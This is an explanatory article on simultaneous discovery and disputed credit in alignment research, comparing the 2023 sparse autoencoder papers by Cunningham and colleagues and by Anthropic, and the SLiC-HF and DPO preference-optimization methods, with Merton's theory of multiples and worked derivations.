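# Simultaneous discovery and disputed credit between AI labs and academic alignment researchers

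## What being first means in alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out when they do not. They develop training methods, test for deception and other unwanted behaviour, and try to understand what goes on inside a model. Some work for the companies that build the most capable models, and the rest work elsewhere. Several times since 2022, the two groups have published closely related methods, sometimes within days of each other.

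The best-known coincidence dates from autumn 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) described a way of breaking a language model's internal numbers into parts that a person can interpret, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), all at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described much the same technique in *Towards Monosemanticity*. It is unclear which group had the idea first, or how anyone could tell.

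In this field, a "lab" usually means a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Outside researchers are people who don't work for a lab, including university academics, nonprofit staff, people on fellowships and independents. They are often all called "academic", which is a poor name because many of these people work outside universities. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, listed Gmail contact addresses and affiliations with EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), MATS (a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers), the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research (which tests models for dangerous behaviour).

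### Priority and multiples

Priority is the standing a researcher has among other researchers for having been first with a result. The sociologist Robert K. Merton made it a subject of study in 1957. He argued that scientists give their findings away and that the only property they keep is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part". Stein (2024) quotes this line in *Incentives in Science* to explain why people who earn nothing from a discovery still fight over it. Priority therefore requires both being first and being acknowledged as first, and a researcher can have one without the other. The chemist Henry Cavendish was first to make many discoveries but left them unknown to others, so for a long time he had no priority, and later scientists made them again.

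A multiple discovery, or "multiple", is a result that two or more groups reach without taking it from one another. Merton had collected 264 of them by 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his conclusion that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that those made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) held that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. On this view, the events of autumn 2023 can be explained without a leak or borrowing. A reader commenting under *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a forum post by a member of the outside team, agreed and took the episode as a sign that no single team was critical.

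Merton attached a condition that people tend to leave out. Historians see the scientists who solved a problem but rarely those who worked on it and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people must work on a problem before its solution becomes likely.

A list of examples cannot show how often multiples happen, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, which gathers the attempts to count them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had lost a race to publish at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already lost one on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, that makes about 2.5% per project. A near-census of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 gives 2.9%, and the figure for US patents is around 0.02%. If somebody abandons an idea and the chance of another person publishing it stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody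 has published it after twenty years is 54% at the upper rate (0.97²⁰) and 67% at the lower, so publication by someone else is far from inevitable. The constant rate is a guess, though, and Clancy thinks that ideas whose importance is obvious in advance attract far more duplication than the average paper does. Alignment has no comparable count, and its best-known methods may well be ideas whose importance was obvious in advance.

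Chance alone can also produce multiples. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, describes the historian Derek de Solla Price's analogy of a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples. The number of hands on an apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability of exactly k hands is about e⁻¹/k!. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, and 264 get two or more. Merton's total is also 264, but this is a coincidence. Price thought the pattern fitted Merton's data. If it does, it is evidence against Merton's view, because more than a third of the possible discoveries in this model are never made.

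Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested that curve on a large scale and rejected it. They started from a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ counts later papers that cite the new paper and none of its references, Nⱼ those that cite both, and Nₖ those that cite only the references. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with D above 0.2 and treated two as versions of one discovery when both had displaced the same predecessor. The sizes of the resulting groups had a long tail, with many more large groups than a Poisson process predicts, as did Merton's own 264 cases. Li and colleagues interpret this as refuting the Poisson model but confirming Merton's main claim.

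### The case against multiples

That reading depends on a loose definition of sameness. One of their sibling pairs consists of the 1953 DNA papers by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data before they finished their model, so the two papers share more than a predecessor, and a citation count cannot detect that additional connection.

More generally, some sceptics argue that most multiples are different discoveries that somebody grouped together afterwards. Bikard traces the dispute. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that an earlier list of 148 multiples confused the type with the individual, since Morse, Henry, Steinheil, and Cooke and Wheatstone all built electric telegraphs, but not the same one. The historian Yehuda Elkana made a similar argument about the conservation of energy, whose supposed co-discoverers were answering different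 questions. He would count two discoveries as simultaneous only if they give "related answers to similar problems". Don Patinkin, writing about rival claimants to Keynes's *General Theory*, added a stricter test, that the idea must be part of the work's central message and not just mentioned in passing.

Readers cannot use Merton's list to answer these objections, because he and Elinor Barber, who helped compile it, never published it, and Bikard could find no detailed account of how they chose the cases. Merton did see the difficulty, and asked how much two discoveries must overlap to count as the same.

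The sociologist Susan Cozzens asked how scientists come to treat some contributions as the same discovery, since no two are identical. Four teams found the opiate receptor, and third parties established that their work counted as one discovery by citing the teams together, though 269 of the 510 citations to the four papers mentioned only one team. Bikard used this idea to search for simultaneous discoveries, looking for pairs of papers with no author in common, published no more than a calendar year apart, that later authors keep citing side by side. The search found 578 simultaneous discoveries, 39 of which involved both a university and a company, so the situation in alignment has plenty of precedent. This method identifies papers that a field treats as the same discovery, but it doesn't show whether one team had heard of the other's work.

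Both camps have a point about alignment, and which is right depends on the case. Nearly all projects match when described as broadly as "both teams trained sparse autoencoders," though their equations and experiments almost always differ.

### The dates an idea can have

Who was first also depends on which date is used, and an idea has at least six. Someone conceives it, and later an experiment works. If this happens inside a company, the company may start using the method on its own models, perhaps for months, before anyone mentions it in public. The first public mention may be a talk, a forum comment or a paragraph in a post about something else. Then comes the preprint, a paper released before peer review, and finally the peer-reviewed version. The team that conceives an idea first can easily be the second to release a preprint.

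Only the last three dates reliably leave a public record. Other fields have ways to record the earlier ones. Structural biologists deposit each finished protein structure in a shared databank, which keeps it secret until publication, a median of 5.1 months later according to Stein. A team at the National Institutes of Health deposited one structure on 27 June 2005, and a rival team at Scripps made the same structure public the next day. The deposit shows that the NIH team had finished before it could read the Scripps result. Until 2013, US patent law gave the patent to the first to invent, even if someone else had filed earlier, and it had a formal procedure for determining who that was.

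Alignment research has no such registry. The evidence for the private dates is code histories and internal documents, if their owners choose to share them, and otherwise memory. Merton's rule of thumb about memory was that when a biography says its subject cared nothing for priority, a priority dispute will appear a few pages later. Harvey Cushing, a fellow surgeon, called William Halsted "indifferent to matters of priority". A book that quotes this remark includes, some twenty pages later, a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by "about six years (or five)".

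A paper's public date can also vary between citations. The outside team's preprint is from September 2023. The peer-reviewed version appeared at a 2024 conference with the names in a different order, so the same work is also cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists it with the conference's name and the date October 2023, the same month as Anthropic's paper. A reader who relied on that list would not see that the outside team's preprint came out first.

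### Where the work appears

Most machine learning papers first appear on arXiv, a free server that dates each version. Its moderators screen submissions but don't referee them. The main conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) referee papers, which takes months, and they have rules about how long a rival paper must have been out before reviewers expect authors to know of it.

Labs also publish on their own websites, where they choose the date and don't need outside review. Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on one of these, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where it is dated 4 October. Anthropic's news page for the paper is dated 5 October.

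The remaining channel, online forums, is peculiar to this field. LessWrong is a public discussion site where people post essays and early results for readers to vote and comment on. Posts on its more selective sister site, the Alignment Forum, also appear on LessWrong. Both outsiders and lab staff use these sites, and *Towards Monosemanticity* was also announced on LessWrong. A forum post can precede the corresponding paper by months, and an academic who searches only for papers may never find it.

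### Activations and preference training

Some technical background is unavoidable, because whether two methods are "the same" often turns on it.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the usual notation, in which h is an activation vector from one fixed layer and has D entries. In the two small models that Cunningham and colleagues studied, D was 512 and 1,024. Most entries, and most single neurons, do not stand for just one thing. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

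Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction d is another list of D numbers, scaled to length 1, and it can mix many neurons. The dot product h·d, which multiplies h and d entry by entry and sums the results, measures how much of that direction is present. Researchers can also intervene by replacing h with h + αd, where α sets the strength, and watching how the output changes. Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each h as a sum of a few of them. Steering vectors use the intervention to change behaviour.

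The other piece of background is training on human preferences. People compare two answers, a and b, to the same prompt x and mark the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a widening gap pushes the probability towards 1. In the last step reinforcement learning adjusts the language model π to maximise

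average r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is an answer the model produces, π₀ is the model before this step, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from those of π₀. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an approximation, and without the penalty the language model tends to find odd answers that score well but that no person would prefer. A smaller β lets the model move further from π₀ to raise its score.

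### The main cases

Preference optimization trains a model directly on pairs of compared responses, without reinforcement learning. The versions at issue are Google DeepMind's SLiC-HF and Stanford's Direct Preference Optimization. Inoculation prompting asks for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model shows less of it under ordinary prompts. Watermarking, a borderline alignment topic, hides a statistical signal in generated text that a detector can find.

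| Method | Earlier public appearance | Later public appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | May 2022: preprint from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | May 2023: LessWrong post by other outside researchers |
| Text watermarking | November 2022: Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, outlines unpublished work in a lecture | January 2023: preprint from the University of Maryland |
| Preference optimization | Mid-May 2023: SLiC-HF preprint, Google DeepMind | Late May 2023: Direct Preference Optimization preprint, Stanford |
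| Sparse feature dictionaries | September 2023: preprint, Cunningham and colleagues | 4 October 2023: lab website, Bricken and colleagues |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025: two preprints within days, one with Anthropic staff among its authors | November 2025: Anthropic publishes further experiments |

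## Independent discovery or common source: sparse feature dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues released their preprint in September 2023, only a few weeks before Anthropic's paper of 4 October. Anthropic had publicly described its project in May, so its paper can't have begun as a response to the preprint. The two discoveries may still not be independent, because both teams might have learned the method from somebody else or talked to each other while they worked.

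### Grades of independence

Independence comes in degrees, which depend on what passed between two teams before they published.

| Grade | What passed between the teams | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing except the general knowledge of the field | Dated records of both projects, and no recent source in common |
| Shared published source | Both teams read the same earlier work, which held part of the idea | Both cite it |
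| Informal contact | Conversation, comments on drafts, early results | Acknowledgments, forum threads, e-mails |
| Direct borrowing | One team took the idea from the other | A citation, an admission, or details too odd to arise twice |

Merton's definition of a multiple discovery excludes only direct borrowing, so two teams that work from the same published source can still produce one. But it is weaker evidence that the discovery was inevitable, because the source may have given both teams many of the ideas they needed. "No contact" is the hardest grade to establish, since acknowledgments name the people who helped but don't record a lack of contact. Different parts of one paper can also get different grades, since a team may take its problem from one place and its method from another, then get its results alone.

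### How a sparse autoencoder works

Both teams started from neurons that each represent several things at once. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in Arabic. A space of D dimensions has room for only D perpendicular directions, so a model that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction could represent at most D features. It can represent far more if the directions are only nearly perpendicular, but then measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others. If most features are absent from most texts, this interference is rare, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs it. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time.

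To undo superposition, researchers have to find the direction that represents each feature. There are more of these directions than numbers in each activation vector, so the problem is solvable only because few features are active at once. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves it approximately with relatively little computation.

The encoder turns an activation vector h into n coefficients, one for each direction in the dictionary. Usually n is larger than D.

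c = ReLU(Wh + b)

Each row of the matrix W detects one feature, and its dot product with h measures how strongly that feature is present. The bias b shifts these numbers. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree.

The decoder adds up the dictionary directions in those amounts to rebuild h:

ĥ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Training changes W, b and the directions so as to lower the loss, averaged over millions of activation vectors:

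loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight. The network learns the features without labels. Afterwards a person, or another language model, looks at the texts on which a coefficient is positive and tries to identify what they have in common.

In a toy example with D = 2, three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0) for French text, d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for DNA sequences and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for legal language. The rows of W are the same three directions, b is zero and λ is 0.1. If a French sentence produces h = (2, 0), its dot products with the rows are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0). The error is zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

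The coefficients (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) rebuild (2, 0) with the same reconstruction error, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 0.5 for (3, 1, 1) and 0.2 for (2, 0, 0), so training favours the answer with a single active feature.

Suppose that a French passage quotes some DNA, so that h = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The autoencoder finds French at strength 1.5 instead of 2 and misses the DNA, for a squared error of 0.75 and a loss of 0.9. Three features in two dimensions is an extreme case of crowding. With hundreds of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to right angles, but some interference always remains, and several of the later design disagreements are about how to handle it.

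### Where the method came from

These ideas predate 2023. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) traces them to sparse coding in neuroscience, particularly the work of Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in the 1990s modelled how the visual cortex might represent any image with a few active cells out of many. Engineers had built sparse autoencoders by the 2000s. Bricken and colleagues list several groups that applied sparse methods to word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words, including one group that used a sparse autoencoder.

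In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Cunningham and colleagues describe their own approach as similar. Lawson and colleagues point out two differences: Yun's team fitted its dictionary by repeated optimization instead of with an autoencoder, and the dictionary had fewer directions than the activations had dimensions. A dictionary that small can't undo superposition, which by definition involves more features than dimensions.

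Superposition became a research programme in September 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks and found that superposition appeared when features were sparse. To deal with it, they suggested building models without superposition, applying dictionary learning to an ordinary model after training, or combining the two. Anyone who read the paper could have got the idea of trying dictionary learning from it, but the paper did not establish which algorithm would work.

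Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, supplied an algorithm three months later. They did the work at Conjecture, a small alignment company in London, and published it in December as an interim report on the forums. Their main experiment used artificial activations, because the true features of real activations are unknown. They chose twice as many feature directions as dimensions and combined a few into each vector. They made some features more common than others, and some likely to occur together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors without giving it the directions.

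To score the result, they took each true direction, found the learned direction at the smallest angle to it, and averaged the cosines of those angles. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. The SAE recovered the directions almost completely, even with a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary, as long as the sparsity penalty was about right. This surprised them, because they had thought an SAE might rebuild the data well and still learn the wrong directions.

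When Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried the method on a real six-layer language model, the results looked so unlike those from artificial data that they couldn't tell whether they had found anything. They published anyway so that other people could build on the method. *Minor sparse coding update*, their slides on work done mainly in January and February 2023, reported a closer match on a much smaller model. Sharkey later suspected that they had trained the SAEs on the larger model for too short a time. He also regretted dividing the sparsity penalty by the size of the dictionary, which made good settings harder to find. He recalled that one of the Cunningham paper's authors spotted that mistake while working on their project.

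### The two papers of 2023

By summer 2023, the theory and a working recipe were both public. The remaining step was to show that SAEs find meaningful features in a real language model. Both teams did so, using different models and different parts of them. A transformer has a residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and each layer contains an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons.

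| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, public models with 6 and 24 layers | A one-layer model of Anthropic's own |
| Part studied | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 dimensions | The MLP, with 512 neurons |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied: one matrix serves both | Untied: two separate matrices |
| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
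| Training data for the SAE | About 10 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
| Dictionary size | 0.5 to 8 times the number of dimensions | 1 to 256 times the number of neurons |
| Features that never activate | No remedy | Resampling during training |

The figure of 10 million comes from *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, which Robert Huben, an author of the outside team's paper, posted on 7 October 2023. The paper gives a range of 5 to 50 million. Either way, Anthropic used hundreds of times more data. Cunningham and colleagues could finish a training run in under an hour on one graphics card, whereas the Anthropic team included engineers whose job was to scale up the experiments. But Anthropic studied a much smaller language model. By Huben's estimate, it had about 200,000 parameters outside the tables that convert words to numbers and back, compared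 with 19 million and 300 million for the two Pythia models.

Tied weights suited the outside team because they halve the memory an SAE needs and make clear which direction counts as the feature. Bricken and colleagues found that separate matrices let the encoder tilt its detectors away from similar features. In the toy example, an encoder with rows (1, 0.58) for French and (0, 1.15) for DNA turns (1.5, 0.87) into the correct coefficients, 2 and 1. The same encoder does worse on French mixed with legal language, so the tilt helps if French appears with DNA more often than with law. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the paper, trained his own SAE and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. He took this as evidence against tying them.

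That looks like a real difference between the methods, but it depended partly on the layer. When Cunningham and colleagues tried the MLP, so many features were dead (they never activated on any text) that there were sometimes fewer live features than neurons. In an appendix they report that more features survived with two matrices, so on the kind of layer that Anthropic had studied, they had begun to move towards Anthropic's design. They didn't have Anthropic's other remedy, which was to reset dead features. Four times during training, Bricken and colleagues looked for features that hadn't activated for 12,500 steps and reset each one to match an input that the SAE was rebuilding badly.

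Huben described both teams as following the lead of the interim report. Anthropic stayed closer to the report in some respects, working on MLP activations with separate encoder and decoder matrices, as Sharkey and colleagues had. The outside team changed both of these but kept the report's single bias.

The tests differed more than the designs. Cunningham and colleagues used an OpenAI procedure in which GPT-4 describes a feature from passages that activate it, and GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored much higher than the alternatives in early layers of Pythia-70M, matched an older statistical method in layer 4, and were barely better in the last layer. Even the good scores were modest. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11,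 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

They also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. The model should complete a sentence in which Alice hands a snack to somebody with "Bob", the other person mentioned. They swapped in feature values recorded from a version of the sentence with another name, and counted how many swaps it took to change the answer. It took fewer swaps with SAE features than with directions found by principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data. But the SAEs lost a good deal of information. Replacing one layer of Pythia-70M with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, from 25 to 40.

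Bricken and colleagues had better evidence about individual features. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training text but 81% of the places where one feature was active, and 98% of the places where it was strongly active. When they forced this feature to its maximum, the model began producing Arabic. They say they chose such features because these were easy to check, so one author also scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. They could usually find a matching feature in a second model trained from a different random start. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. Features from the main dictionary preserved 79% of what the MLP contributed to the model's predictions.

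Each paper supplied evidence that the other lacked. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, which is so simple that its features might not have carried over to larger models. They cite the outside team's results on models with several layers as reassurance that they do. The outside team had shown that the method worked on ordinary public models, but had weaker evidence that any one feature matched its label. Which team was first depends on the result in question. The outside team published the first paper on SAE features in a language model with several layers, while Anthropic gave the first demonstration with billions of training examples.

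### What the teams knew of each other

Three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, Huben wrote that he didn't know how directly the interim report had inspired the paper. He had not shown Anthropic his comparison beforehand. He thought each team had been pleasantly surprised to find the other working along similar lines.

Much of the answer was already public. The interim report thanks Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments. It also discusses his 2022 paper on how another kind of autoencoder learns sparse features when trained on noisy data, so he had partly reached the idea independently. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Bricken and six colleagues wrote that they were now concentrating on dictionary learning, that Sharkey and colleagues had investigated the same approach, and that the Conjecture team had sent them helpful comments.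 Bricken's group used the interim report's recovery score in their own experiments. Two of them also compared its SAE with older dictionary-learning algorithms. They leaned towards the SAE because the older algorithms might be powerful enough to find features the language model itself can't use, but they complained that the SAE was fragile. By early June, Bricken at Anthropic and members of the outside team had each reproduced the interim report's result on artificial data.

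For the next few months, information flowed mostly from the outside researchers to Anthropic. They posted their progress on the forums in June and July, including a report of more than 600 interpretable features in a small model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) did not mention SAEs. Anyone at Anthropic could follow the outside project, and somebody did, because the October paper compares its features with those in Logan Smith's forum posts and offers an explanation for an oddity he had found. The outside team had no comparable view of Anthropic's experiments. But Anthropic had set out its interest in the SAE before the forum posts began, so it can't have got the method from them.

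There was private contact as well. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, one of the five core contributors to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on earlier drafts. Bricken and colleagues thank four of the five authors of the outside paper for detailed comments. Neither acknowledgment gives dates or describes what changed as a result. (Cunningham later crossed over, and appears as an author in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for August 2024.)

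The two papers differ in how much credit they give. Cunningham and colleagues say that the interim report motivated their work, which is unsurprising, as Sharkey supervised the project and is the last author. They cite four earlier Anthropic publications but not the May update. Bricken and colleagues call the outside work "a parallel investigation" that *Toy Models of Superposition* had prompted. They add that Sharkey and colleagues deserve credit for concentrating on the SAE when Anthropic was treating it as one of several options. Elsewhere they say that the outside researchers had investigated the SAE "independently", which can only mean that the two groups ran separate projects, because in the same sentence they trace the outside work to Anthropic's earlier paper.

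The case therefore combines a shared published source with informal contact. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave both teams the problem, and the interim report gave them a tested method. One member of the outside team had co-written the interim report, so calling it a common source for two separate teams overstates the outside team's independence. Nothing on record suggests that either 2023 paper's results came from the other.

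This weakens the episode as an example of Merton's inevitability, because both teams had read instructions that a third had published ten months earlier. It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have settled on the SAE without them. Its paper credits Bricken with first implementing SAEs there and arguing for them, but gives no date. In a later review of the interim report, Sharkey himself guessed that it had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. If he is right, the method would have arrived soon anyway, and the report mainly brought it forward slightly and let two teams explore it in parallel.

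### The 2024 variants

Once SAEs had caught on, several groups worked on the same two problems. One was shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty makes every feature look weaker than it is. In the toy example, the loss for a French coefficient of c is (2 − c)² + 0.1c, which is lowest at c = 1.95 rather than the true value of 2. The other problem was dead features, which got worse as dictionaries grew. In one dictionary from an Anthropic paper of May 2024, which reached arXiv only later, just 12 million of the 34 million features were alive.

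| Variant | First released | Developers | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE | April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Separates the test for whether a feature is active from the measurement of its strength |
| TopK SAE | June 2024 | OpenAI | Keeps the k largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty |
| Transcoder | June 2024 | Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda | Predicts an MLP's output from its input, where an SAE rebuilds its own input |
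| JumpReLU SAE | July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones alone |

With a TopK SAE and k = 1, the French coefficient in the example stays at 2 because no penalty shrinks it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. In their tests, the TopK SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE at the same sparsity and about as well as a Gated SAE.

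Their citations show that some parts of the paper are more independent of earlier work than others, and they openly acknowledge what they borrowed. They took the TopK rule from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey and say so in the abstract. They use the SAE of Bricken and colleagues as their baseline. For one of their two ways of deciding how long to train, they follow Jack Lindsey and colleagues, whose work on scaling laws Anthropic had published in an informal update in April 2024.

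Gao and colleagues use the word "concurrent" for something much smaller, a method of preventing dead features that they note Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had also presented. Training starts with an encoder that mirrors the decoder. The SAE's weights are therefore tied at first, like the outside team's in 2023, but the two matrices diverge during training, like Anthropic's. Anyone who knew both 2023 papers had what they needed to devise this method. Combined with an extra loss term that gives dead features something to learn, it left only 7% of the 16 million features dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without any remedy.

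Two labs arrived at the same trick at about the same time, after reading the same papers. The label "concurrent" means that Gao and colleagues didn't build on Conerly's version. It doesn't rule out earlier contact, and there had been some in this small field. Three of the nine OpenAI authors, Leo Gao, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu, appear in the acknowledgments of the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

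Transcoders are harder to classify. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024, Adly Templeton and three colleagues described training a sparse network to predict an MLP's output from the residual stream just before it. They had already found interpretable features with this method, and they explained that its main advantage was making it easier to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. The network was a transcoder, though they didn't call it that, and they described it five months before the paper that made the name familiar.

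Five months is a long gap for concurrent work in machine learning, which would make the January note a precursor. But the note was a few paragraphs long and gave no figures for how well the method worked, and Anthropic asked readers to treat everything in the update like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The interim report of December 2022 had carried a similar warning, but it contained a full method and detailed experiments, so other people were able to rebuild the method from the text.

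Not every coincidence of this kind ended with rival papers. Two teams that had each devised a nested "Matryoshka" SAE published together in 2025.

### SAEs in 2026

Researchers still use SAEs and disagree about what the features are. In his review, Sharkey had warned that SAEs probably don't find the features that matter most to the model's computation, and that a list of features doesn't explain how they interact. Some later work has pursued those doubts. Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose argue in the title of a 2025 paper that transcoders beat SAEs for interpretability, and another paper from the same year examines whether SAEs are useful at all. In January 2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* approached the question through the model's weights, and in April *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* proposed another change to the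 training. In June, Anthropic's interpretability team published a short update on a version of SAEs that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

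## When two methods are the same idea: preference optimization

On 17 May 2023, a Google team submitted *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a preprint on training language models from human preferences without reinforcement learning. A Stanford team released another, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), later that month. Both methods start from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and adjust the language model to make that answer more probable relative to the other. Google published first, by two weeks at most, but that gives it priority only if the two methods are the same discovery.

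Two methods can be "the same" in at least four ways. They can share a goal, such as learning from preferences without reinforcement learning; a derivation, which is the argument that leads from the goal to a formula; or a loss function, which is the quantity that training lowers. They can also produce equally good models in practice. None of these guarantees the others. For example, different derivations can lead to the same loss function, and training with different loss functions can produce indistinguishable models.

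### Deriving DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective as the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a prompt x, the language model π should maximise its reward r minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀:

average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with the answers y drawn from π.

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the same answers, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

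average of [log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β].

The next step is to turn this into a single KL divergence, because the minimum of a KL divergence is known. The reward term moves inside the logarithm as a factor exp(r(x,y)/β) that multiplies π₀(y|x). The product is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), makes it one:

Z(x) = sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over every possible answer y

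π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best model is π*. Its probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

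This solution is exact but hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues get around the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward model's formula for human choice, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is P(a beats b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and cancels. This leaves

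P(a beats b) = σ(βm), where m = log(π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π*(b|x)/π₀(b|x)).

The number m measures how far the odds of a over b have moved from where they stood in the original model. The last step puts the model in training, π, in place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. That means minimising

DPO loss = −log σ(βm), averaged over the pairs.

Training no longer requires a separate reward model or answers generated by the model. It is now a classification problem on a fixed set of pairs. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to the term β log(π/π₀), which now serves as the reward.

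Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, restricting the reward to the form β log(π/π₀) does not limit which human choices it can predict or which best model it can lead to. Two rewards that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best model, and every family of rewards that differ only in this way contains one of that form.

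Each training step raises the log-probability of a and lowers that of b, with a weight of β · σ(−βm). The weight is large when the implied reward ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. In their experiments, removing the weight could make the model degenerate.

### The SLiC-HF loss

The Google loss for one pair is

max(0, δ − log π(a|x) + log π(b|x)) − λ log π(t|x).

The part before the last minus sign is a ranking margin loss. It falls to zero once the log-probability of a exceeds that of b by the margin δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The rest is a regulariser with weight λ. It is ordinary supervised training on a target text t, either a summary written by a person or the best of the model's own samples. Like the KL penalty, it keeps the model near its starting point, but it doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory. DPO, by contrast, needs π₀'s probability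 for both answers in every pair.

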